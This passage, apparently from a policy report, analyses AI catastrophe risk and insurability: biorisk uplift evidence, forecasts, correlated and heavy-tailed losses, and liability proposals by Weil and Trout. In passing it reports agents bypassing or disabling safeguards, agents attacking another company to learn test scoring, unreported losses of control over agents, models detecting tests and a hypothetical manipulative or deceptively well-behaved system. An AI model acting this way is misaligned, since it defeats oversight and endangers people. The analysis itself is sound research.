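Sceptics can point to several findings. Before the 2025 trial, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in their accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Chan and colleagues warn that models' test scores can be inflated because the questions may resemble their training data. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes the development of specialised tools as "steady, incremental progress".

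Forecasters don't rank biological weapons as the most likely cause of an AI-driven disaster. In mid-2026 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. The experts most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and placed deliberate weaponisation of AI in a second tier. But that threshold is so low that their ranking is little guide to which danger could kill millions.

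The main objection to the reassuring evidence is that it is old and covers beginners, the people least likely to succeed. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. By the time the trial team published its results in February 2026, the models it had tested were no longer the best. A graduate student in biology can recognise many wrong answers and already has some of the manual skill, so AI might remove the last obstacle for such a person while doing little for a beginner. In February 2026, METR was still calling for researchers to start designing trials of how much AI helps experts. Chan and colleagues also cite an argument that the importance of hands-on skill is overstated.

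Testing has not kept up with the models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of whether its new model helped beginners plan an attack better than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

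The sceptics are right that nobody has shown AI taking a beginner all the way to a working pathogen. But the published laboratory trials didn't test people with training, so they don't show whether AI gives such people dangerous help.

### Accidents

All of these studies are about people who might want help to do harm. Biologists call protection against such deliberate misuse biosecurity. There is far less evidence on how AI affects biosafety, which is protection against accidents.

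An accident could need fewer steps than an attack, because a well-equipped research laboratory already has the knowledge, materials and skill. Those three steps together had a 1 in 200 chance of success in the earlier example, and an accident would skip them, leaving only release and transmission. An AI agent could contribute by ordering an experiment without recognising the danger, or by continuing after a safety check should have stopped it.

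Nobody can say with much confidence how likely this is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members are AI companies, discusses loss of control mainly as a possibility as agents take over more laboratory work. It gives no example of an agent causing a biological accident. The closest evidence is indirect. The brief cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable the safeguards built into biological software. Agents have also run laboratory equipment successfully, so they have the technical ability to cause an accident, but successful demonstrations with harmless materials can't show how often an agent would make a dangerous mistake.

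Automation might also prevent accidents. People get tired and skip steps, and a robot can handle samples in a sealed cabinet without exposing anyone to infection. Overall, automation could make lab work safer or more dangerous, probably depending on whether a person has to approve dangerous steps.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is the best-known attempt to quantify the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 3% under the first estimate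 and 14% under the second.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that the annual risk is now 1.5%, because the experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would also be a great help in the laboratory, and the trial with beginners gave reason to doubt that.

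In a follow-up survey reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

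Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the participants in the follow-up had initially put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter had put it at 1% or more. The survey's definition of "human-caused" also included accidental releases, so the figures do not measure the risk of an attack alone.

The answers are more useful for comparing scenarios than for measuring the risk. If a new trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against manipulation and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

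GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases with expert judgement to estimate the risk from lone attackers only. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The trial results suggest that models from mid-2025 were far from enabling that many more people to make such a virus, at least among beginners.

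### What a pandemic could cost

Lloyd's (2024) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimate that a hypothetical pandemic would cost the world $13.6 trillion in lost economic output over five years, almost four times the loss in their payments scenario. As before, this figure is a probability-weighted average of three versions, which range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. Lloyd's puts the expected loss at $396 billion, which implies about a 2.9% chance of such a pandemic over five years.

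The scenario is based on past pandemics and includes no AI failure, so its probability is not an estimate of the risk from AI. The size of the loss is more relevant, because lockdowns and travel restrictions cost much the same whether a virus came from an animal or a laboratory. A pathogen designed to be unusually harmful could do more damage than any pandemic on record.

Lost output is also only part of the damage. GDP falls when factories and airports close, but it barely changes when a retired person dies or someone spends years in poor health. In GovAI's figures, 12,000 deaths are valued at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, 1.6 million deaths would count for as much as the $13.6 trillion in lost output. Economists usually set such values higher in richer countries, so a dollar estimate can make a pandemic look smaller if most of its victims live in poorer ones.

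## Why losses that arrive together cannot be pooled

A pandemic, a payments failure or a wave of selling by trading agents would bring an insurer many claims at once. An example with invented figures shows how this affects the price of cover. An insurer sells each of 10,000 companies a policy that pays $10 million if an AI failure stops its business. Each company has a 1% chance of such a failure each year. The insurer can expect an average of 100 claims a year, or $1 billion, which is $100,000 per company.

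If the failures are independent, the number of claims stays close to 100. Even a one-in-200-year loss, the usual regulatory standard, would mean only about 126 claims. The insurer therefore needs about $260 million beyond its expected claims. If investors want 7% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $18 million a year, which adds less than 2% to the premium.

Now suppose all 10,000 companies depend on one AI model, which fails in 1% of years and stops them all. Each company's risk is unchanged, and expected claims are still $1 billion a year. But all 10,000 companies now claim in the same year, on average once a century, and there are no claims in other years.

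| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $1.26 billion | $100 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $0.26 billion | $99 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 7% | $0.02 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Total premium, before running costs | $1.02 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Premium per company | $102,000 | $793,000 |

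When the failure is shared, the premium is roughly eight times the expected claims. A company that bought this policy for a century would pay about $79 million and could expect to claim $10 million once. Some companies would buy it anyway, because a loss in the second year could ruin them, but many would not.

The multiple depends on the assumed 7%. It would be about four at 3% and about eleven at 10%. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, a study of insurance against natural disasters, found that premiums in real markets were also high relative to expected losses, especially after a disaster. Most insurers had bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, although in theory such reinsurance is the most valuable.

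### Why a larger pool doesn't help

Most real pools would fall between these two extremes. The correlation between two policies' losses, written ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always strike together. Let n be the number of policies and σ² the variance of the yearly loss on one policy, meaning the average squared distance between that loss and its expected value. If every pair of policies has the same correlation, the variance of the average loss per policy is

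σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

This comes from adding the n policies' own variances, each σ², to the n(n − 1) covariances between different policies, each ρσ², and dividing the total by n². As n grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero. The second term doesn't contain n, so selling more policies doesn't reduce it.

In the example, σ is about $1 million. With 10,000 independent policies, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of about $10,000, which is small compared with the expected loss of $100,000. A 1% correlation between losses on different policies raises the standard deviation to about $100,000. Selling a hundred times as many policies would cut the standard deviation to about $1,000 if losses were independent, but would leave it at about $100,000 with the 1% correlation.

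The formula used earlier for forecasters follows from this one. Applied to insurance, it gives the number of independent policies that would be equally risky:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the losses on any two policies have a correlation (ρ) of 1%, 10,000 policies spread risk only as well as 99 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent policies can never exceed 1/ρ, or 100 in this case, however many the insurer sells.

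In the betting experiment described earlier, from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, the correlation between agents' errors was about 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This equivalent number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the number of agents varied from 5 to 40. Mixing two families of models raised it to a little over two.

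The study attributes much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. An insurer could not apply these figures directly to its policies, because the experiment used fairly small open models and questions with two possible answers, and most wrong answers never lead to a claim. The correlation between claims could be far lower than 0.70, though even a correlation of 0.01 removes much of the benefit of a large pool.

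An insurer also can't always judge its worst year from a single correlation figure. In one pool, the failure rate varies from year to year, so companies tend to have bad years together. If the rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for such problems, a correlation of 1% means the one-in-200 year costs about $5 billion. In another pool, failures are independent except that once in 10,000 years a shared flaw stops every company. The correlation is again about 1%, but the one-in-200 year costs only about $1.25 billion. The second pool's insurer would meet the regulator's standard with very little capital and could still face a $100 billion loss.

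Insurers can make losses less correlated by spreading their policies across providers. If the 10,000 companies were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the one-in-200 year would involve one model and cost $33 billion. The premium would fall from eight times the expected claims to just over three times. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) recommends that insurers manage the share of their business that depends on each provider, rather than turn away individual customers because of their provider. But a few companies supply most of the models, which limits how far insurers can spread their policies. The gain would also be smaller if models from different companies shared flaws.

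### Heavy tails and infinite averages

Every claim in the example was $10 million, but real losses vary enormously. Researchers often describe very uneven losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest possible loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail.

If m is $1 million and α is 1, one loss in ten exceeds $10 million, one in 100 exceeds $100 million, and one in 1,000 exceeds $1 billion. Losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the expected loss. Those between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also contribute $2.3 million, as does every further tenfold range. The total grows without limit, so the expected loss is infinite and no premium could cover it. The same is true whenever α is 1 or less.

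Actual losses are finite because the world's wealth is finite. A policy limit also makes the insurer's expected payment finite: $3.3 million per loss with a limit of $10 million, and $7.9 million with a limit of $1 billion. Without a limit, an insurer's past losses would be a poor guide to the danger, because even after 100 of these losses there would be a 90% chance that none had exceeded $1 billion.

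*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a test of whether pooling can work: a large total should be more likely to come from many losses than from one. The Pareto example fails this test because a single loss has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding $200 million, while two given losses have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both exceeding $100 million. The book concludes that nobody should sell uncapped insurance where a catastrophe is possible.

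If α is below 1, pooling can increase an insurer's risk even when the losses are independent. Suppose α is 0.5 and an insurer exchanges one whole policy for a 1% share in each of 100 similar policies. A loss on any one policy must now be 100 times as big to cost the insurer the same large amount, but a loss that big is still one-tenth as likely. Because the insurer is now exposed to 100 policies, it is about ten times as likely to lose at least that much. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) proves a general result of this kind, that not diversifying is better when losses are extremely heavy-tailed.

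Nobody knows whether losses from AI are so extreme that their average is infinite. Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A lawsuit of that size is still very weak evidence of an infinite average. Trout and colleagues also estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are noisy. Even if both trends are real, premiums could rise, because the capital an insurer needs depends on the largest losses.

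### When a small pool is worse than none

Ibragimov and Walden show in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* that pooling can fail to help even when losses are capped, if the range of possible losses is wide enough.

Suppose each insurer has $10 billion in capital and covers one disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. The disasters are independent, and the insurers in a pool share every loss equally.

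| Insurers in the pool | Each insurer's share of one disaster | Yearly chance that each insurer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 billion | 1% |
| 2 | $25 billion | 2% |
| 4 | $12.5 billion | 3.9% |
| 5 | $10 billion | 0.1% |

In a pool of two or four insurers, a single disaster still bankrupts every member, and each member is exposed to more disasters than it would be alone. With five insurers, each can just afford its share of one disaster's losses, so the pool fails only if two disasters happen in the same year.

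*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) explains how a market for catastrophe insurance can fail to form. Insurers' owners have limited liability, so they lose only their capital, whether the bill is $12.5 billion or $50 billion. Sharing the risk benefits them only if enough others join, and nobody wants to go first. Insurers may then refuse to cover the disasters, even though the industry has enough capital to share them. The paper suggests that a central agency could help by getting insurers to join together.

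Pooling also makes the insurers fail together. Without a pool, one of the five insurers fails in about 5% of years, but two rarely fail in the same year. With the pool, all five go bankrupt together in 0.1% of years. *Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) argues that risk sharing can therefore be good for each firm but bad for society, and that the best arrangement may involve less sharing.

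These results apply to separate disasters. If all five insurers covered customers of the same AI model, a failure of that model would cause losses for all of them at once, and exchanging shares of those losses would leave each insurer with as large a loss as before. A central agency could persuade them to cooperate, but cooperation would not reduce the risk.

### Berliner's criteria in finance, cybersecurity and biology

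Independence between losses is only one condition for insurance. Berliner's 1982 book, *Limits of Insurability of Risks*, set out a checklist that insurers and researchers still use. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) presents it as nine criteria, of which five concern the losses, two the market, and two public policy and the law. The table combines the last two criteria and applies the list to a severe event in each domain.

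| Criterion | Mass selling by trading agents | Attack on widely used software | AI-assisted outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are random and independent | No, because agents react to the same news | No, though ordinary break-ins are fairly independent | No for closed businesses, partly for deaths |
| Insurers could survive the largest loss | Unclear, since some losses are other traders' gains | No for a long failure of payments | No for lost output, yes for deaths on COVID-19's scale |
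| The average loss per event is moderate | Probably, if prices recover quickly | Yes for a break-in, no for a long outage | No |
| There are many separate risks | Many firms, but few separate events | Many break-ins, few large outages | Very few events |
| Insurers can learn what customers know | Hard, because trading strategies are secret | Partly, because insurers can test security | Partly for laboratories, not for attackers |
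| Premiums cover costs and are affordable | Doubtful | Yes for break-ins, doubtful for a shared outage | Yes for life and health, no for lost output |
| Customers accept the limits on cover | Doubtful for large banks | Often for break-ins, less so for outages | No for long closures |
| Public policy and the law allow the cover | Doubtful, as it might reward reckless trading | Mostly | Mostly |

These ratings are judgements, and several could change with better evidence. The finance column is the least certain, because a crash that reverses in minutes would do far less damage than one that starts a bank run. In cybersecurity, the rating depends mostly on the size of the event. Schanz and colleagues likewise describe small cyber losses as fairly independent and losses from a widespread outage as potentially closely correlated. An insurer can therefore profitably cover break-ins but still be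 unable to cover a worldwide failure of the software its customers share.

### The failure of a shared model provider

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce Berliner's list to six criteria and score eight representative AI threats against them. They single out the failure of a shared model provider as a new kind of problem for insurers. This threat meets two of the criteria because nobody can predict when it will happen, and policyholders have too little influence over the provider for insurance to make them cause a failure through carelessness. It partly meets a third because providers publish some records of past failures, but too few to estimate the frequency reliably. It fails the other three because the losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound and the premium would be unaffordable.

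The paper identifies the lack of independent losses and affordable cover as the decisive problems, and the worked example supports this. Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of customers keeps growing. But an insurer with 10,000 policies of $10 million each knows that it can't owe more than $100 billion. The cover still isn't cheap, because the insurer needs enough capital to pay that amount.

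Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but Leung and colleagues think a provider failure would be harder to write into a contract. A storm has a name and a measurable wind speed, so insurers can agree in advance which losses to attribute to it. There is no agreed scale for how badly an AI model has failed.

Chatbot errors meet all six criteria in the assessment, which assumes that errors at different companies are often independent. That assumption is reasonable when a chatbot misreads one company's refund policy. But a faulty update could make chatbots at thousands of companies give the same wrong answer, and those errors would be as hard to insure as a provider failure. An insurer therefore can't tell from the type of error alone whether it can pool the losses.

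Leung and colleagues also say that a serious provider failure would prove them wrong if it caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. That would suggest claims were less correlated than they expect.

### COVID-19 and 150 years of premiums

The pandemic caused losses at nearly every business at once, and they were far too large for insurers to cover. Business interruption insurance replaces income lost while a firm can't operate, and it normally pays only after physical damage such as a fire. Schanz and colleagues estimate that insurers worldwide collected about $30 billion a year in premiums for it. In 2020 the World Bank expected the pandemic to reduce output by more than $4.5 trillion that year. Covering that loss would have taken 150 years of business interruption premiums, or almost three years of premiums from every kind of property and casualty insurance.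 Schanz and colleagues expected business interruption insurance to cover less than 1% of it.

The report comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies, and the heads of Allianz and AIG co-sponsored the research. The industry had an interest in showing that it could not pay for lockdowns. The 150-year figure also compares a forecast of all lost output with premiums that insurers had never meant to cover a pandemic, so it shows how large the gap was without estimating what proper cover would have cost.

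The cited industry experts expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years. A $4.5 trillion loss spread over that period comes to roughly $110 billion to $150 billion a year. Holding enough capital to pay it at any time would cost roughly another $300 billion a year, at the 7% annual cost of capital assumed earlier. To cover both amounts, businesses would have to pay about fourteen times what they paid for all business interruption cover. Property and casualty insurers had only about $1.6 trillion in capital, so they would have needed outside money to cover the loss.

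Lockdowns also made pandemic losses harder to insure because governments decided when businesses closed and for how long, and insurers had no records from which to predict those decisions. Schanz and colleagues add that governments might close businesses too readily if private insurers bore the cost. Demand was also weak, and few businesses bought PathogenRX, a policy that offered them pandemic cover before 2020.

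Life and health insurance remained workable, mainly because a pandemic doesn't lead to a claim on every policy. A lockdown can close most of a city's restaurants at once, but COVID-19 killed only a small fraction of the people with life insurance. Insurers can also use epidemiologists' long records of deaths in past outbreaks to set premiums. People with individual life policies tend to be healthier than the general population, because insurers usually ask about their health before covering them. Many life insurers also sell annuities, which pay an income until the customer dies, so a pandemic that increases their life insurance claims also reduces their annuity payments.

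Health insurers were partly protected because hospitals have a fixed number of beds, which limits how much treatment they can provide and charge for. In many countries, patients also postponed so much other care that insurers saved more on it than they paid for COVID-19.

A deadlier disease would be harder for life insurers to survive. Schanz and colleagues cite a standard scenario with about 500,000 extra deaths in the United States, which would cost life insurers roughly $15 billion, or 3% of their capital. A repeat of the 1918 influenza, with 1.9 million extra deaths, would use up about a quarter of their capital. They estimate that 4.3 million extra deaths would use up half and presumably threaten the industry's existence. Life insurers could therefore cope with an AI-assisted outbreak on the scale of COVID-19, but perhaps not with a pathogen designed to be far more lethal.

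### What low limits achieve

Schanz and colleagues write that the limits of insurability are "not set in stone", and that a risk is insurable if a buyer and an insurer agree on the cover and its price. They also say that failing one of Berliner's criteria is enough to make a risk uninsurable, but the first view fits the history of insurance better. Insurers cover hurricanes, which strike thousands of homes at once, by limiting how much they can lose and sharing the rest.

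In the worked example, the insurer could cut the limit on each policy from $10 million to $1 million. The shared failure would cost it $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Expected claims would fall to $100 million a year and the premium to $793 million, which is still about eight times the expected claims. A lower limit reduces every figure in the same proportion, so it does not by itself make the cover better value.

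It does make the risk small enough to combine with others. Suppose a reinsurer takes on this $10 billion risk along with nine unrelated disasters, such as earthquakes and storms, each with the same cost and 1% annual chance. Two or more would happen in only 0.43% of years, which is below the 0.5% allowed by the one-in-200 standard, so $10 billion is enough to back all ten. The cost of that capital is split ten ways, and the AI premium falls to about 1.6 times the expected claims. Many companies would probably buy the cover at that price.

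The same method would not work with the original $10 million limits. The reinsurer would need nine unrelated disasters with insured losses of $100 billion each, and few disasters cause losses that large. Schanz and colleagues put the insured loss from Hurricane Katrina at $76 billion. The calculation also assumes that an AI failure wouldn't reduce the value of the reinsurer's investments, but a severe failure might.

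Low limits therefore make some cover possible by leaving most of the loss with the policyholders. After the shared failure, each company would receive $1 million towards a loss of $10 million, and together the companies would bear the remaining $90 billion.

Trout and colleagues think that individual companies could buy cover for AI risks with limits in the billions by 2030. If 100 companies each had $1 billion of cover and relied on the same model provider, its failure could cost insurers $100 billion. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from model providers' failures for as long as those losses remain uninsurable, so the high limits they expect would apply mainly to mistakes that companies make separately.

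## Why the risk is hard to price, and why liability law falls short

To set a price, even an insurer with unlimited capital would need some idea of how often AI failures will happen, how much harm they will do and which customers are most likely to cause them. The risk also depends on how careful AI developers are, and they have less reason to be careful if no court could make them pay for the damage.

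### Claims records that go out of date

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small amounts of cover, then adjust the price and raise the limits after a few years of claims. Trout and colleagues expect this approach to fail for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. If an insurer sets its prices from three years of evenly spread claims, the average claim is 18 months old and dates from when agents could handle tasks less than a twentieth as long as they can now. Longer tasks could increase losses, but newer models also make fewer simple mistakes, and insurers can't tell from old claims which effect is stronger.

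A new model can also raise the risk for companies that don't use it. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was skilled at finding flaws in shared software. Once attackers obtained a model with similar abilities, if not before, a hospital that used such software was at greater risk even if it had changed nothing. The new model had no defect, and an insurer that inspected only the hospital would have seen no reason to raise its premium.

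Insurers can sometimes price a risk even when records are scarce. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviewed how insurers handled four kinds of catastrophe. It found that they priced a danger fairly well when they knew about it but were unsure of its size, and badly when they had not thought of it. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers are now well aware of AI failures in general, but few would have predicted that agents in a test would attack another company to find out how the test was scored.

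### What developers know and insurers don't

Developers know far more about their models than insurers do. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If so, an insurer that relied on public information would have missed about two-thirds of them. Insurers may also overestimate how well businesses manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed it adequately, and another in which only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

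These gaps can drive careful companies out of the insurance market, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful and have a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million, while the other half are careless and have a 5% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone at least $300,000 a year, which is three times a careful company's expected loss. Some careful companies will then go without cover. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the premium rises towards $500,000 and more careful companies leave.

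The opposite can also happen. Trout cites studies in which cautious people bought insurance and overconfident people did not, though it is unclear whether companies behave the same way. If they do, compulsory insurance would bring in the riskiest developers, and careful developers might have to subsidise them.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. Insurers try to counter this moral hazard with deductibles, inspections and conditions, such as requiring staff to log in with more than a password. But a liability insurer loses money only when its customer has to pay, so it can benefit as much from legal tactics as from safety. Trout cites research that found lawyers hired by cyber insurers helped companies hide damaging information.

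The evidence on insurance's overall effect is mixed. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, but insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents. Trout attributes the difference to insurers working harder at prevention when a single loss could hurt them badly.

### How nuclear insurers managed with few accidents

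Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. A 1981 study worked backwards from insurers' premiums and concluded that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years. A 1975 report commissioned by the American government had estimated once in 20,000. A country with 100 reactors would therefore expect such an accident every four years by the insurers' estimate, but every 200 years by the report's. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

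The insurers were right to worry more than the government did, but the accident rate implied by their premiums may have been much too high. Premiums also cover the cost of capital and a margin for uncertainty, so they can imply a higher rate than an insurer expects. At one accident in 400 reactor-years, the United States would have had about ten in the four decades after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It had none, although the industry improved its safety during that time.

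American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that insurers formed to cover the nuclear industry, permanently employs nuclear engineers who inspect and rate each plant. A poor rating adds a surcharge to the plant's premium. The ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports and with a mostly private index kept by the industry, which suggests that the engineers could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones without waiting for an accident.

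Inspection was also worthwhile because the pool had few customers, each with a large policy, and no competitor could copy its work and undercut its prices. The pool also limited its exposure. The most it will pay has hardly risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

### Testing a model in place of inspecting a reactor

Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI agents before covering them and to use the scores when setting premiums. The tests would include deliberate attempts to make an agent fail. This could work well for common errors, because an insurer can run thousands of trials in a day instead of waiting years for claims.

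Rare errors are much harder to measure. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a year would make about 300 serious errors a year. A catastrophe might also depend on circumstances that nobody thought to include in the test.

An AI test result also goes out of date faster than a reactor inspection, because a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, while a provider may replace a model within months. Engineers understand how a cracked pipe leads to an accident, but nobody can yet examine a model and reliably predict what it will do in a new situation. Some models can also detect that they are being tested.

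The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to have great difficulty pricing the technical risk of a particular AI company, as they have had with cyber risk. Trout accepts that this will be hard, but replies that premiums can still reflect easily checked facts, such as a company's size and which industries use its products. That would give a developer a reason to release its models less widely, but wouldn't reward it for making them safer.

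### When the damage exceeds the company's value

Liability law is supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they do. This threat deters a company less if it could never pay the full amount, and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A court could take at most the whole company, which would cover a twentieth of the harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $50 million. A safety measure that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the owners only $25 million, so liability alone gives them no reason to pay for it. They would also gain nothing from reducing the possible harm to $100 billion, since that would still bankrupt the company.

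Trout (2025) checked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Several start-ups probably could not, though their finances have changed a great deal since then. Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof was not the main thing distorting developers' decisions. But the harm in the example is $1 trillion, fifty times as much, and a claim of that size would exceed even the largest companies' net assets as Trout describes them.

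Sharing liability among AI companies would help to some extent. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make all frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would also encourage them to monitor one another. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil estimates that joint liability would raise the largest harm a court could compensate by less than a factor of ten. For the $50 billion developer, the maximum would be less than $500 billion, far short of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

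Courts can't award damages after human extinction or a disaster that ends the rule of law. A developer that cared only about money would therefore treat such an outcome as no worse than ordinary bankruptcy.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Under current American law, most victims of an AI system would have to prove that its developer was negligent. They would need to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and not building the model doesn't count as one. Weil wants strict liability instead, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, just as the owner of a pet tiger pays if it bites someone. Victims would then not have to prove negligence, but a bankrupt developer still couldn't pay them.

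Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes dealing with harms too large to compensate by awarding punitive damages, on top of the victims' compensation, in smaller cases. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, where some suffer severe side effects. The developer or drug company would compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar but more cunning system might have caused a catastrophe.

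How much each case must cost depends on how often such near misses happen. If there are N near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, developers face the full cost of the catastrophe only if the punitive damages in each case are

$1 trillion / N.

With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the $50 billion developer would owe $1 billion for each, which it could pay. With only ten, it would owe $100 billion for each, more than it could pay. The proposal works in full for this developer only if there are at least 20 near misses per catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this weakness and suggests that lawmakers might need to require prior approval if near misses turn out to be rare. Near misses would be rarest with the most dangerous kind of system, one that behaved well until it had a chance to do great harm.

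Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore base the damages largely on how closely the near miss is linked to a possible catastrophe, so that developers would save the most by fixing faults that could also cause one.

### Trout's objections and alternative

American courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Trout (2024) warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that Weil's proposal to do so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil agrees that the change would be a lot to ask of judges and thinks legislation is more likely to achieve it.

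Trout's practical objections would remain even if legislators agreed. Harms closely linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and juries would probably estimate the risk inconsistently. A developer might also spend money on better lawyers instead of better safeguards, judging that to be the safer investment.

Trout's alternative is a compulsory government insurance scheme in which developers pay a fee each time they train a powerful model. If experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee might be $100 million. The developer would pay in advance, so it would face a cost for the risk even if it could never pay for the disaster.

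The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To reward honesty, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns an information score of

log(share who gave the answer / share predicted to give it).

If 30% of experts choose "above 1 in 1,000" but the group predicted that only 10% would, the answer scores log 3, or about 1.1. An answer less common than predicted gets a negative score. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most of the others to be honest.

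Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own answer, and fining companies that coordinate their answers. Even honest experts may have little idea how likely an unprecedented disaster is, although a jury would face the same difficulty with less expertise. Developers would at least know the fee before training began.

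### What Weil and Trout have argued since

Weil's position has changed little. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagreed with scholars who saw liability mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrived. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) warned that abandoning liability could leave a regulatory vacuum. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil again proposed combining strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

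Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off even if it made AI safer, because the cost of insuring them against injury would rise dramatically and could exceed the value of the extra safety.

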